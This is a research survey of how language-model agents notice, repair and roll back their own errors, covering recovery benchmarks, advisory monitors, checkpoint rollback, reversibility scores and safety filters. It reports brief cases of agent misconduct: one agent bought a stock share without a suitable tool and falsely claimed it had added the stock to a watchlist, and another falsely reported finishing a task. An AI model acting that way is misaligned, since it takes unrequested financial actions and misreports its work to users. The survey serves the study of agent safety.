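Like a cloned robot policy, a language model has to work with the results of its own earlier actions. Ross and Bagnell's bound covers the worst case, in which every step after the first error is wrong. Self-conditioning, which has been measured in language models, is milder because past errors only make later ones more likely. Like DAgger, reinforcement learning trains a model on situations it has produced itself, which may be one reason why thinking models are less affected by their own errors.

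The main difference is that a language model's context accumulates, so errors usually stay there even after the model corrects them. A robot policy that sees only its latest observations has no record of a stumble once the robot has regained its balance. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, describes how agents reuse flawed intermediate results in later decisions. But memory can also help. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) finds that robot policies with longer contexts perform better when they choose a new action at every step, because human demonstrators also act on what happened earlier.

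Unlike a robot's physical state, part of a language model's state can be deleted. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns reduced self-conditioning in models without thinking. But changing the history can make things worse if the outside world still contains the error. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) examines 319 situations in which an agent had already saved a wrong value. One intervention rewrote the agent's history to show the correct value but left the wrong value saved, so the agent had a false record of the world.

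There is also no natural measure of how far a language-model agent is from familiar conditions. A displaced gripper's distance from its usual path can be measured in centimetres. The number of wrong tokens in a context is a poor equivalent, because one reminder can correct a long series of wrong counts, while a single mistaken assumption can ruin a whole plan. One substitute is to resume a run from different points and see whether it can still succeed. *PIVOT* (2026) did this with failed travel plans and identified the point of no return in 20 cases. It came at the first step in four cases, partway through in 14 and at the last step in two. Errors often became visible after this point.

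Shen and colleagues instead train a supervising model to estimate how much an intervention would change the result. In training, they try several interventions at the same point in a run and compare the outcomes with those of runs left alone:

q(s) = average of | result after an intervention − result without one |

A high q shows that the outcome can still change, but not that the agent is off course, because an intervention that ruins a good run also raises q. A second part of the training therefore rewards interventions that improve the result. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, the trained supervisor raised performance by 6.66 points while intervening less than once per task on average. Before training, the same supervisor raised it by 1.84 points.

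## Do language-model agents notice and repair their own errors?

To recover from a mistake, a language-model agent has to notice it, repair its effects and still finish the task. Most benchmarks start the agent from a clean state and record only whether it finishes. Several benchmarks from autumn 2026 instead start agents after something has gone wrong, as RoboRecover does with robots. Agents seldom recover fully in these tests, although the models tested predate the newest releases.

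### Resuming just after an error

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected errors that agents had made on their own. Ten open-weight models attempted tasks in three simulated environments. τ²-bench covers customer service, with another language model playing the customer. BFCL has scripted requests that change the data in various applications, and AppWorld has personal apps that the agent controls through code. A program flagged changes that departed from a reference solution, and a review removed those that were valid alternatives.

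The result is a set of 129 errors, with software that can restore the exact state just after each one. Such errors rarely produce an obvious sign that something went wrong. For example, when an agent enables roaming on the wrong phone line, the tool reports success.

In 5,760 runs, twelve models continued from these states under four levels of help. A complete recovery meant correcting the error, leaving protected data intact and finishing the task. In customer-service tasks, the agent also had to follow company policy and tell the customer about the error. The two GPT models ran only in τ²-bench and BFCL.

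| Help given | Corrected, all models | Fully recovered, all models | Corrected, GPT-6.1-sol | Fully recovered, GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 21% | 16% |
| Notice that an action was wrong | 2% | 2% | 21% | 15% |
| Location of the wrong action | 2% | 2% | 27% | 16% |
| Repair plan | 11% | 5% | 43% | 27% |

GPT-6.1-sol recovered most often at every level of help. In customer service, the other eleven models corrected no errors at the end of a run until they received a plan. GPT-6.1-sol corrected 24% of errors there without help, 29% with a notice, 37% with the location of the error and 42% with a plan.

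Finishing the task was a poor sign that an agent had repaired its error. In AppWorld, 40 of the 84 runs that finished the task left the original error in place, including some where a duplicate payment remained. Conversely, Llama-3.3-70B with a plan corrected ten customer-service errors but did not meet the customer's goal in any of those runs.

In BFCL runs with a plan, agents corrected the error at some point in 84 runs, but later undid the correction in 13 of them. Even when the software made the correction, agents undid it at least once in 20 of 180 runs. Because an agent can undo a repair, just as a controller can leave its safe set after entering it, evaluations have to check the agent at the end of a run as well as at the moment of repair.

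A smaller comparison suggests that recovery can improve quickly between models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol each made 54 unaided attempts at customer-service tasks that involved an error with a known fix. GPT-5.5 finished the task in 36 attempts but never corrected the error. GPT-6.1-sol finished the task in 50 attempts, corrected the error in 27 and recovered completely in 20. Both models ran at low reasoning effort, so the figures may understate what they can do.

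### Which errors can still be fixed

The low recovery rates are partly due to errors that may be impossible to fix. To measure recoverability directly, independent of any agent's skill, Dokme and colleagues looked for a sequence of permitted actions that would correct each error before they tested any agent. They found and executed one for 57 errors, and proved from the environment's code that none existed for 15. Whether the other 57 can be corrected remained unknown.

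With a plan, GPT-6.1-sol recovered completely only from errors among the 37 customer-service and BFCL errors with a known fix. It recovered from 54% of those, twice its overall rate. No model corrected an error that had been proven impossible to fix, and models corrected only four of the errors for which it was unknown whether a fix existed. Of the 57 errors with a known fix, 12 went uncorrected by every model at every level of help.

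Dokme and colleagues also examined 30 BFCL runs step by step to find when repair became impossible. They counted an action as the exact point of no return only if they could reach the correct state from just before it and prove that no route existed just after it. They found nine such actions, and each was the error itself. In another 14 runs the error was still fixable at the end, and the remaining seven runs were inconclusive.

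In those nine cases, the agent had no time to notice and repair the error, so only a check before the action could have helped. In the other 14, it had the rest of the run to do so. In the failed travel plans in *PIVOT*, by contrast, the point of no return usually came partway through. But the two studies measure different things, because a plan can become impossible to complete through several choices that are each harmless alone. Some of the seven inconclusive BFCL cases may also have become unrecoverable gradually, which is harder to prove.

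One of the nine cases shows how strict the test is. A user asked an agent to add Zeta Corp's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no tool for this, so it placed an order to buy one share and reported that the stock was on the list. The trading system can cancel an order but cannot delete its record, and its order counter only goes up, so the agent cannot return to the original state. But a user who just didn't want the share might regard cancellation as a full repair. As with Krakovna and colleagues' vases, whether the error counts as reversible depends on how much of the world the designer includes in the state.

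### Errors that surface late

An agent working on a desktop computer may not see the effects of an error until much later. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked for the user's usual restaurant order. It failed to open the order history at step 3 but carried on, and the mistake became evident only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished.

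The benchmark built to study such cases joins shorter tasks into long ones in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. It stores the correct value at every step, so researchers can trace a failure to its root cause. Across 619 failed runs by six agents, errors in planning and perception, such as choosing records from the wrong year, accounted for 57.3% of root causes. Mistakes in carrying out an action, such as a wrong click, accounted for 19.1%. Errors became evident a median of 17 steps after the root cause.

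Each agent then took over its own failed runs, 0 to 25 steps after the root cause. It received the history with no warning about the error and had up to 100 further steps. The table shows the share of cases where at least one of three attempts succeeded. The clean-start column is for the shorter source tasks.

| Agent | Clean start | Takeover at the root cause | Best result at any takeover point | Runs that noticed the error |
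|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 85.0% | 20.1% | 25.5% | 16–32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.9% | 0.0% | 7.7% | 19–44% |
| Kimi-K3 | 66.9% | 11.6% | 23.1% | 8–19% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% | 22–33% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 9.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 14–26% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 14–26% |

The longer tasks explain some of the drop from the clean-start scores. Each agent also faced only cases it had already failed, which lowers its score for the same reason as in RoboRecover. The figures for Claude Opus 4.8 probably come from few cases, since its non-zero success rates of 4.5%, 5.3% and 7.7% would fit 1 success in 22, 1 in 19 and 1 in 13.

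Averaged over the six agents, the success rate was only slightly higher in runs where the agent noticed the error (15.6%) than in runs where it did not (12.2%). Agents often identified a problem and then left the affected data unchanged, or repaired only some of the consequences. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noticing, because some errors may be both easier to notice and easier to fix.

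GPT 5.5 noticed more errors when the takeover came 25 steps after the root cause than when it came after 20 (21.0% compared with 16.2%), but its success rate fell from 25.5% to 18.9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the later state shows more of the damage but less of its origin. The agents kept only the 20 most recent screenshots, so by the later takeover the screenshot of the mistake was gone. Fewer runs were long enough for the later takeover, so a change in the mix of cases may also have contributed.

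### Clean-start scores and recovery

Like robot policies, these agents can do well from normal starts and still recover poorly. Clean-start scores separate the strong desktop agents from the weak ones, but they do not rank the strong ones by recovery and are of almost no use for predicting which agents notice their errors. OpenCUA-72B, the weakest from a clean start, noticed errors more often than Kimi-K3 at every takeover point.

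*AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly loose relationship between success from the start and success after an error in agents that operate phones. The researchers restored 80 runs to the first error identified by human reviewers and let other agents continue. FinalRun succeeded in 66% of the same tasks from the start and 44% after the error. Gemini Flash 3.8 succeeded in 51% from the start and 54% after the error. An agent can do as well after an error as from the start because it also inherits the correct steps that came before the error.

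The software around a model also affects recovery. Gemini Flash 3.0 recovered in 27.5% of cases by itself and in 67.5% inside MobileRun, a framework that repeatedly reassesses the situation and replans. But MobileRun raised the model's success rate on tasks attempted from the start by almost as much, from 40% to 78.75%. The framework seems to make the agent better at phone tasks in general, with little sign of a separate benefit for recovery.

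### Failures with and without an error message

Tests with deliberately broken tools help explain why agents overlook their own mistakes. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) introduced four types of fault into 24 multi-step tasks from BFCL and ran six models 1,920 times. Timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters produced error messages. In the fourth type, the tool appeared to work but returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number off by 20% to 60%.

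Agents treated the tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and in 58.8% of runs with a silent wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the tool had worked, so some of the silent faults they seemed to detect were probably false alarms. The three faults with messages had nearly identical detection rates, although they called for different responses, so agents seem to react more to the message than to the content of the result. Agents' own errors usually come with a success message, which puts them with the silent faults that agents detect less often.

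Kraishan instructed two Claude models to check briefly after each call whether the result was what they expected, but their detection of silent faults did not improve, going from 60.6% to 59.6%. The test covered only one wording and one family of models.

Silent faults did little damage to the final state of the environment, perhaps because agents often read the wrong value without writing it anywhere. They could still report it to the user. The damage was hard to measure because two fault-free runs of the same model and task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Of the four faults, only a missing tool clearly reduced that figure, to 39.9%.

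*OrchestraBench* (2026) reports an even sharper contrast for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a chain of arithmetic steps. When a tool failed, the agent did the calculation by hand and recovered in all 30 runs. It never recovered when the fault was misleading material in its context, conflicting results from other agents or an action taken too early. Retrying reproduced the error because its cause was still there. But recovery from tool failures fell to 70% when the prompt gave the task a business setting.

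Even when a failure is obvious, the agent must find another way to complete the task. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) has 830 questions that an agent can answer by combining some of 4,450 functions. The benchmark disables the first function the agent tries, but always leaves another route to the answer. All the models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had trouble switching to a backup plan. Larger models were more accurate overall but still did worse when a function failed, and the difficulty grew with the number of irrelevant functions. These models are now old, and the paper's main lasting contribution is its design, which separates the ability to replan from the ability to spot a mistake.

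More reasoning before each action does not reliably help agents notice or repair their errors. In Kraishan's comparison of three pairs of related models, the reasoning versions noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often, changed their next action 10.4 points more often and recovered about equally often. In AndroidFlux, reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Terra's recovery rate from 27.5% to 45%, but lowered Gemini Flash 3.0's from 41.25% to 27.5%. Lim and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a model's reasoning was trained on operating graphical interfaces.

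This seems to conflict with what Sinha, Arun and colleagues found, which was that thinking removed self-conditioning. But their test did not require models to go back and correct earlier errors, as recovery does.

### Can agents undo their own steps?

In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether desktop agents can return to an earlier state by their own actions. They took runs in which an agent had succeeded and, partway through, pushed the agent off course by one or five steps. The agent then had up to ten steps to get back. A program replayed the remaining actions of the original run, because a screenshot alone could miss hidden changes, such as an altered configuration file. The agent passed if the task still succeeded and the screen matched the original.

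Agents rarely returned to an earlier state without being told to. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open-source agent tested, did so in less than 1% of cases on average. Telling the agents to restore the earlier state and showing them what it looked like raised the success rate by an average of 17.86 percentage points. The agents could therefore undo their steps in some cases where they did not do so unprompted.

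The unprompted results do not show how often agents recover in general, because an agent can also correct an error without returning to an earlier state. For example, an agent that has typed a wrong date can type the right one over it without first clearing the field. The test would normally count this as a failure, because it replays the original actions, which assume the earlier state.

General-purpose models gained more from the instruction than agents specialised in operating computers. Bang and colleagues suggest that extensive training on runs that only move forward weakens an agent's ability to go back. This fits the results for robots trained on demonstrations with few corrections, but the specialised agents also differ from the general-purpose models in size and underlying model.

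Adding a recovery step made little difference to success on full tasks. The success rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 38.8% to 41.6% for Qwen3.5-9B, but fell from 54.9% to 51.6% for EvoCUA-32B. None of these changes is certain, because each setting had only two runs and the results varied widely between them. The failures suggest why a poor recovery can be worse than none. For example, after an incomplete return, one agent scrolled down to find a font in a menu that was no longer open.

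The benefit of going back also depends on when the error occurs. In a larger set of 312 phone cases, Lim and colleagues compared resuming just before the error with resuming just after it. Going back raised success by 8.8 percentage points when the agent had taken at most three steps before the error, but by only 3.4 points when it had taken seven or more. They also left the error in place and chose the agent's next action. After early errors, an action from a run that had recovered did no better than one from a run that had failed, but after late errors it did 5.9 points better. By the time of a late error, the agent has done more work worth keeping, and a single good action may be enough to resume it.

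### Training on recoveries

Ross and Bagnell's analysis suggests training an agent on the states its own errors lead to, and Hu and colleagues did this for desktop agents. They let Qwen3.5-35B continue from failed runs with hints. After each failed attempt, the next hint was more specific, first naming the wrong step, then adding the evidence against it and the data it had affected. If every attempt failed, a stronger model took over. A program kept only the continuations that completed the task. The researchers then removed the hints and trained the model on 8,577 of these recoveries, so that it would learn to find and repair errors without being told about them.

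Training on recoveries raised the share of errors the model noticed from 19.9% to 35.2% on failures from tasks outside the training set. Training on the same amount of text from successful runs raised it only to 23.6%. When the model began tasks from a clean start, its success rate rose from 9.2% to 24.5% after training on recoveries, but only to 13.8% after training on successful runs. The advantage therefore came from the content of the recoveries and not just from more practice at the same kind of task.

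Complete recovery improved much less. On the original model's own failures, it rose from 1.2% to 4.7% when the new model took over at the root cause, and stayed at zero when the takeover came 20 or more steps later. When the new model took over Kimi-K3's failures at the root cause, it succeeded in 16.6% of cases, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3, but after 20 steps it succeeded in 15.2%, compared with 23.1% for Kimi-K3. Kimi-K3 was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it had already failed every case.

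Training only on errors may make an agent less successful from a clean start. Lim and colleagues trained a small phone agent with reinforcement learning on states just after an error. Its recovery rate rose from 21.5% to 30.8%, while its success rate from a clean start fell from 20% to 18.5%. These percentages would fit 65 test cases, which would make the drop a single task. Training on a mixture of ordinary states, states just before an error and states just after one gave rates of 26.2% for recovery and 27.7% from a clean start.

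### Monitors that advise the agent

An agent that does not notice its own error may still respond to an outside warning. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) presents LivePlan, which monitors an agent as it fixes software bugs. LivePlan separates deciding whether to intervene from writing the advice, because a language model asked to do both tends to find a problem even when there is none.

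In LivePlan, the agent is supposed to find the bug, reproduce it, write a fix and test the fix. A monitor uses fixed rules to detect skipped phases, loops, repeated actions and long stretches in one phase. The limit is seven steps, because the longest stretch averaged 5.6 steps in successful runs and 7.6 in failed ones. LivePlan blocks the action if the agent is about to skip a phase or is looping, and lets it through if the signs are milder. In both cases the agent receives advice, either a standard message or a next step suggested by a stronger language model.

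The table shows the share of bugs that each of three models fixed as the agent on the Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software problems.

| Method | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 21.8% | 13.2% | 52.5% |
| New plan based on an earlier run | 18.8% | 18.2% | 50.4% |
| Rules with standard messages only | 25.0% | 18.9% | 54.2% |
| Advice every five steps | 28.8% | 26.1% | 54.5% |
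| LivePlan | 34.1% | 28.4% | 58.0% |

On SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of problems, LivePlan raised the success rate by 5 to 11 percentage points. The advising model was stronger than the agent in every test, so part of the improvement may come from the adviser's better knowledge of how to fix the bug. But the method that gave advice every five steps used the same advisers and did worse.

LivePlan did better than regular advice because it did less harm. Across the three models, regular advice led to 99 fixes that the agent had not found alone, compared with 92 for LivePlan. But it also spoiled 44 runs that had succeeded without advice, compared with 11 for LivePlan. In one case, the adviser told an agent to keep searching just after the agent had found the bug. By the time better advice came, the agent had decided to stop. Ordinary variation between runs accounts for some of the fixes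 and some of the spoiled runs.

A whole new plan can do even more damage. One included an edit to a file that did not exist, and the agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file. A suggestion for a single step offers fewer chances for such mistakes.

Agents can also fail to carry out correct advice. Liu and colleagues found that this happened in nearly all the runs LivePlan spoiled. One agent received a list of all five changes that the fix required. It made some, later reversed one it had decided was wrong, and submitted an incomplete fix. In SecondChance, giving agents the exact commands that would repair an error raised corrections by 14.4 percentage points over an ordinary repair plan. Complete recoveries rose by only 3.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

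*Wink* (2026) describes another system that intervenes when coding agents misbehave, and lists other reasons why runs fail to recover. The agent stopped too early in 22% of the failed recoveries the researchers examined. Faulty tools or editors accounted for 19%, and difficult conflicts between versions of the code for 11%. In another 11%, the agent misjudged its own state.

LivePlan's rules apply to the form of the agent's work, not its content. They suit programming, where good work tends to follow a known sequence and tests can reveal a bad fix. They would be less useful against the planning errors in CUA-Recovery, because an agent that copies figures from the wrong year can still go through every phase in the right order without repeating itself.

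## Can an agent be returned to an earlier checkpoint instead?

A robot that breaks a vase cannot restore the room from a saved copy. It needs a person or a learned reset policy to reset its surroundings, and a reset policy can undo only some of the robot's actions. Much of a language-model agent's environment, however, is data that a computer can easily copy and restore. These agents seldom repair their own errors, so engineers have built software that saves checkpoints during a run and rolls the agent back to one after a mistake.

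### What a rollback has to restore

Suppose an agent is working on a company's accounts. At step 20 it overwrites a spreadsheet, saves a wrong conclusion in its long-term memory and emails a supplier. At step 40 the error is discovered, and the software tries to restore everything to its state at step 19.

The context is easy to restore because it is only text and the software can delete everything after step 19. To restore the files, the software has to reverse later edits, bring back deleted files and remove new ones. A running program also holds data in memory that no file contains, and saving that data takes separate tools.

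Long-term memory is harder to roll back. If the checkpoint leaves out the memory store, the wrong conclusion will still be there after the rollback. Deleting that entry may not be enough. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, points out that a deleted fact can survive in summaries and search indexes made from it.

The email is on the supplier's computer, so no local copy can bring it back. All the agent can do is send another one.

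Agent frameworks already have some of the features needed to return an agent to an earlier checkpoint. According to *MatOS* (2026), LangGraph saves checkpoints from which a run can resume or branch, and DeepSeek Harness keeps an event log that it can replay.

### Rewinding the context and the files together

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the context and the working files together each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it can use a rewind tool to pick an earlier checkpoint from a list and write a short memory of what went wrong. The software then restores both the context and the files from that checkpoint and adds the memory to the context. It reads the steps before the checkpoint from a log instead of running them again, so an email sent in one of those steps does not go out twice.

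They tested this on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks with 5 to 12 requirements each. Whenever the agent submitted its work, a program reported the first unmet requirement. A run failed if the program reported the same requirement five times in a row. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks when it carried on after each report, and 87.8% when it could rewind. The gains in two other agent frameworks were 23.2 and 15.8 percentage points. Rewinding helped modestly on tasks that took few steps and much more on longer ones.

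One task shows where the gain comes from. The agent had to repair a library for reading astronomical images, then catalogue a collection that included six deliberately damaged files, which had to stay unchanged. GPT-5.4 mini repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files. When it continued from there, it made new damaged files that did not match the originals. When it restarted from the beginning, it got the files back but lost its repairs, and it failed in all 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, it made the same mistake, went back to just before the catalogue step, and finished the task with the repairs intact.

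Restarting can be worse than continuing. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 78.7% of tasks by continuing, 70.8% by restarting with notes from earlier attempts, and 83.1% by rewinding. If there were 89 tasks, as these rates suggest, rewinding completed only four more than continuing.

The most direct test of recovery started from 50 runs that had failed. From identical copies of each failed state, GPT-5.4 recovered in 8% of cases by continuing and 30% by rewinding. The comparison is biased towards rewinding because the sample contains only runs in which continuing had already failed once.

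In all the MettleBench tests, a program notified the agent that its work was wrong. Without such a program, an agent that does not notice its error has no reason to rewind. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their system depends on outside checks to detect a stalled run.

### Keeping the lesson but not the drift

Zhuang and colleagues also removed one component at a time. The table gives GPT-5.4's success rate on MettleBench.

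| What the software did | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rollback | 62.2% |
| Restored files and context, kept the memory | 87.8% |
| Restored only the files, kept the memory | 65.9% |
| Restored only the context, kept the memory | 43.9% |
| Restored files and context, kept no memory | 51.2% |

Two of the three incomplete versions did worse than no rollback. When the software restored only the context, the agent lost all record of its recent edits except the short memory, but the edits stayed in the files.

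Without the memory, the agent returns to the same files and context that led to its mistake. The model in these tests always chose the most likely next token, so it would tend to make the same choice again. Keeping too much is also a mistake. When the rollback restored only the files, the whole failed attempt stayed in the context, and the agent succeeded on only three more tasks than with no rollback. After such a rollback, an agent that had drifted from its goal would still have the history that supports the drift, and most models that inherit such a history have trouble returning to the goal.

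A written lesson can also contain statements that the rollback has made false. If an agent takes a key from a drawer and the software then restores an earlier state, "I have the key" is now wrong, though "the key was in the drawer" is still useful. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory designed to avoid such errors. It holds the original task, facts about how the environment works, a history of what earlier attempts achieved, and an explanation of the latest failure. It leaves out the agent's current state, which the restored checkpoint supplies.

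Their method also has a reviewer, rather than the agent, decide whether to roll back. The reviewer is the same language model with different instructions, and it examines the run every four to eight steps, or sooner if the agent requests it. If it decides to roll back, it looks for the latest checkpoint that doesn't contain the cause of the failure, so that the agent keeps as much good work as possible.

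Yu and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation), ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments) and GAIA (questions that require tools such as web search). The table gives success rates averaged over the three.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery method | 39.2% | 62.9% | 71.9% |
| Written reflection (Reflexion) | 43.9% | 58.1% | 73.5% |
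| Earlier rollback method (GA-Rollback) | 41.0% | 47.7% | 70.0% |
| Rollback with a retained lesson | 47.0% | 69.4% | 76.5% |

The new method beat the best alternative by 3.0 to 6.6 points in eight of nine comparisons. It lost the other, on GAIA with Qwen3.8-27B, scoring 50.7% to Reflexion's 52.6%. On ScienceWorld with DeepSeek-V3, the score was 67.9% with no recovery method, 69.4% with rollback alone, 70.5% with the lesson alone and 76.8% with both.

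Rolling back more often did not improve results. GA-Rollback rolled back about three times per ScienceWorld task, and with DeepSeek-V3 it did much worse than using no recovery method. The new method rolled back about once per task. When Yu and colleagues replaced the new method's flexible review schedule with a fixed one, rollbacks became more frequent and success fell from 76.8% to 69.0%.

A lesson based on a wrong diagnosis sometimes sent the agent back to an approach that could not work. An agent that has adopted the wrong goal might also write that goal into its explanation of the failure. Storing the original task separately may protect against this, but neither study measured goal drift.

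### Which actions an agent can take back

Both systems restore only what their software controls. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's tools into four classes by what it takes to reverse their effects. The table applies these classes to a travel-booking agent with eight tools.

| Class | Meaning | Travel tools |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing in the outside world | Search flights, search hotels |
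| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Draft itinerary, draft packing list |
| Compensable | A later action makes the result acceptable, at a cost | Book flight, book hotel, send itinerary |
| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or it costs too much | Pay |

The reversibility ratio of a task is

ρ = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) / all tools

The ratio here is 4/8, or 0.5. An engineer can calculate it before the agent starts, but it is a poor measure of how much damage is possible. An agent with 99 harmless tools and one that wipes a database has a ratio of 0.99. Zhai and colleagues also conclude that a run of n steps will contain at least (1 − ρ)n costly actions on average. This holds only if costly tools make up at least as large a share of the agent's actions as they do of its toolset.

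Suppose the agent has searched, drafted an itinerary, booked a flight, booked a hotel and emailed the itinerary to the traveller, who then asks for a cheaper hotel. Starting again would mean cancelling the flight too. Zhai and colleagues propose going back to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. Here that action is the hotel booking, so the agent keeps the flight, cancels the hotel, tells the traveller to disregard the itinerary and plans again from there. If it had already paid for the hotel, under this classification it could not fully meet the new request. Getting the traveller's approval before paying could prevent this problem, but using a better model would not.

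In tests with simulated tools and DeepSeek-V3 as the agent, another language model scored the results from 1 to 5. The results scored 3.07 with the rule, 3.17 with a full restart, and 1.99 when the agent ignored the user's change. The difference between the rule and the restart could be due to chance. The rule discarded 0.78 completed steps per run, while the restart discarded 11.41.

The test suited the rule because each change came immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted it, so the agent never had to go back far. In separate simulations without a real language model, when changes came after all the compensable and irreversible actions, the rule discarded 2.1 steps and a restart discarded 7.7. The rule also needs an agent that can replan well. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it scored 2.07, no better than ignoring the change (2.08), while a full restart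 scored 2.48.

### Compensating actions

Database engineers met the same problem decades ago with transactions too long to hold open until every step had succeeded. Their solution, the saga, pairs each step T with a compensating step C. If the fourth step fails, the system runs

C₃, C₂, C₁

in that order. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply this to groups of language-model agents. If an agent has reserved a train and a hotel and the flight booking then fails, the system cancels the hotel and the train. It also records which steps depend on which, so that it can work out what a failure affects and leave the rest alone.

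A saga does not return the world to its earlier state. The hotel may keep a fee, and its records will show a cancelled booking. The room was also unavailable to other guests until the cancellation.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, use a stricter rule for agents that repair faults in cloud computing systems. Every action must have an undo operation, or the system refuses it. Some destructive actions can be made safe, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. The agent works in batches of up to 20 commands, and the system measures the severity of the fault before and after each batch:

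severity = w₁ · alerts + w₂ · broken service agreements + w₃ · lost capacity

where the weights w are positive. If severity has not risen, the changes stay. Otherwise the system undoes the whole batch in reverse order. In one example, severity rises from 12 to 18 while the agent empties a faulty machine, then falls to 9, so the system keeps the result. In another, a bad software image raises it from 15 to 30, and the system goes back to 15.

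Chen and colleagues prove that under this rule the severity between batches never exceeds its starting level. The proof assumes that every undo is exact and that only one agent makes changes at a time. It does not cover what happens within a batch, when customers may notice worse service. On two benchmarks, STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents, using models that are now old, such as GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues concede that perfect undo is still impractical for some changes, including interactions with outside systems.

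### Scoring an action before it happens

STRATUS either has an undo for an action or refuses it. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, grade reversibility from 0 to 1 instead. A person first describes how each tool's effects can be reversed and assigns a confidence w to that description. An action with an exact inverse scores w. If the inverse works only under some condition, such as before a deadline, the action scores w while the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An action that the agent can only compensate for scores

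w · (1 − loss)

where the loss is a number set in advance for costs such as a cancellation fee. Irreversible actions and those with effects outside the system score 0. A sequence of actions gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR refuses anything below 0.80. With full confidence, a booking with a loss of 0.1 scores 0.9 and goes ahead, while one with a loss of 0.3 scores 0.7 and does not.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for airlines, retail and telecoms. For airlines, the average task score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four models and fell for the two strongest. Across all three domains, POLAR improved scores in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. In retail, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

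A likely reason is that customers often want something irreversible, and an agent that refuses cannot complete the task. The score measures whether an action could be reversed, not whether the user asked for it. The airline gains may also come partly from blocking more calls of any kind, an effect the experiment did not separate from that of the scores. The score is also not a certified limit on irreversible calls, because a listed inverse may fail when the agent tries it.

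### Payments and messages outlast the checkpoint

Suppose an agent pays an invoice and the software then rolls the agent back to the step before. The money is gone, but the restored context has no record of the payment, so the agent may pay again. The memory that Yu and colleagues designed omits descriptions of the current state because a rollback normally makes them false, but "the invoice is paid" would still be true. A system that deals with outside services therefore needs a record of the agent's effects on them that no rollback can erase, and the agent has to check that record before acting.

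Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 12 agent frameworks in *ACRFence* and found none that guarantees a call to an outside tool takes effect exactly once.

There is also little research on the problem. In a June 2026 survey, Ding and colleagues classified 435 works and found 269 on retrieving stored information but only 27 on any form of rollback, which they call "the rarest capability". Those 27 include works that restore an agent's own memory or reverse a half-finished task, and even fewer try to undo an effect on the outside world. AgentRewind and the method of Yu and colleagues appeared after the survey, but neither can recall a payment. Ding and colleagues argue that to repair such effects, a system has to record, when it acts, which stored information led to the action. Otherwise, if that information turns out to be wrong, nobody can tell which payments and messages to correct.

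## Can reachability and barrier functions be applied to language-model agents?

A safety filter needs a state, a description of how that state changes, a set of failures, and a fallback. For a car approaching a wall, these are its position and speed, the laws of motion, hitting the wall, and braking. A language-model agent has no obvious equivalents, so researchers have to choose them. They have tried defining them at three levels: the outcomes of the agent's actions in the world, its tool calls, and the activations inside the network.

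### Replacing unsafe actions

Most guardrails for language models classify texts as safe or unsafe and block the unsafe ones. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, point out that blocking can itself be dangerous. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle and its guardrail blocks the next command, the car crashes. Their guardrail, ReGuard, learns a safety value and a fallback policy together, and replaces unsafe actions with safer ones.

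The state is the text the agent has received, such as the contents of a web page, in the form in which a language model encodes it. A simulator supplies the dynamics. The engineer defines failure by results and not by wording. For a shopping agent, the margin is

l = budget − total price of the cart

ReGuard is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, trained with the discounted safety Bellman equation. A language model normally gives every possible next token a score for how likely it is. Training turns these scores into safety values. The discount applies between actions, not between the tokens of one action, because the world changes only once an action is complete. Training considers only tokens that are plausible under the original model, because a search through all 128,256 tokens would probably produce gibberish.

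In the main test, a simulated car moved at constant speed past two obstacles. The model read a description of the scene and chose to steer left, right or straight ahead. The table shows how often each policy got the car to the end of the course when that policy did all the steering.

| Policy | Reached the end | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the car's true position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, trained on text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
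| Trained on another language model's verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
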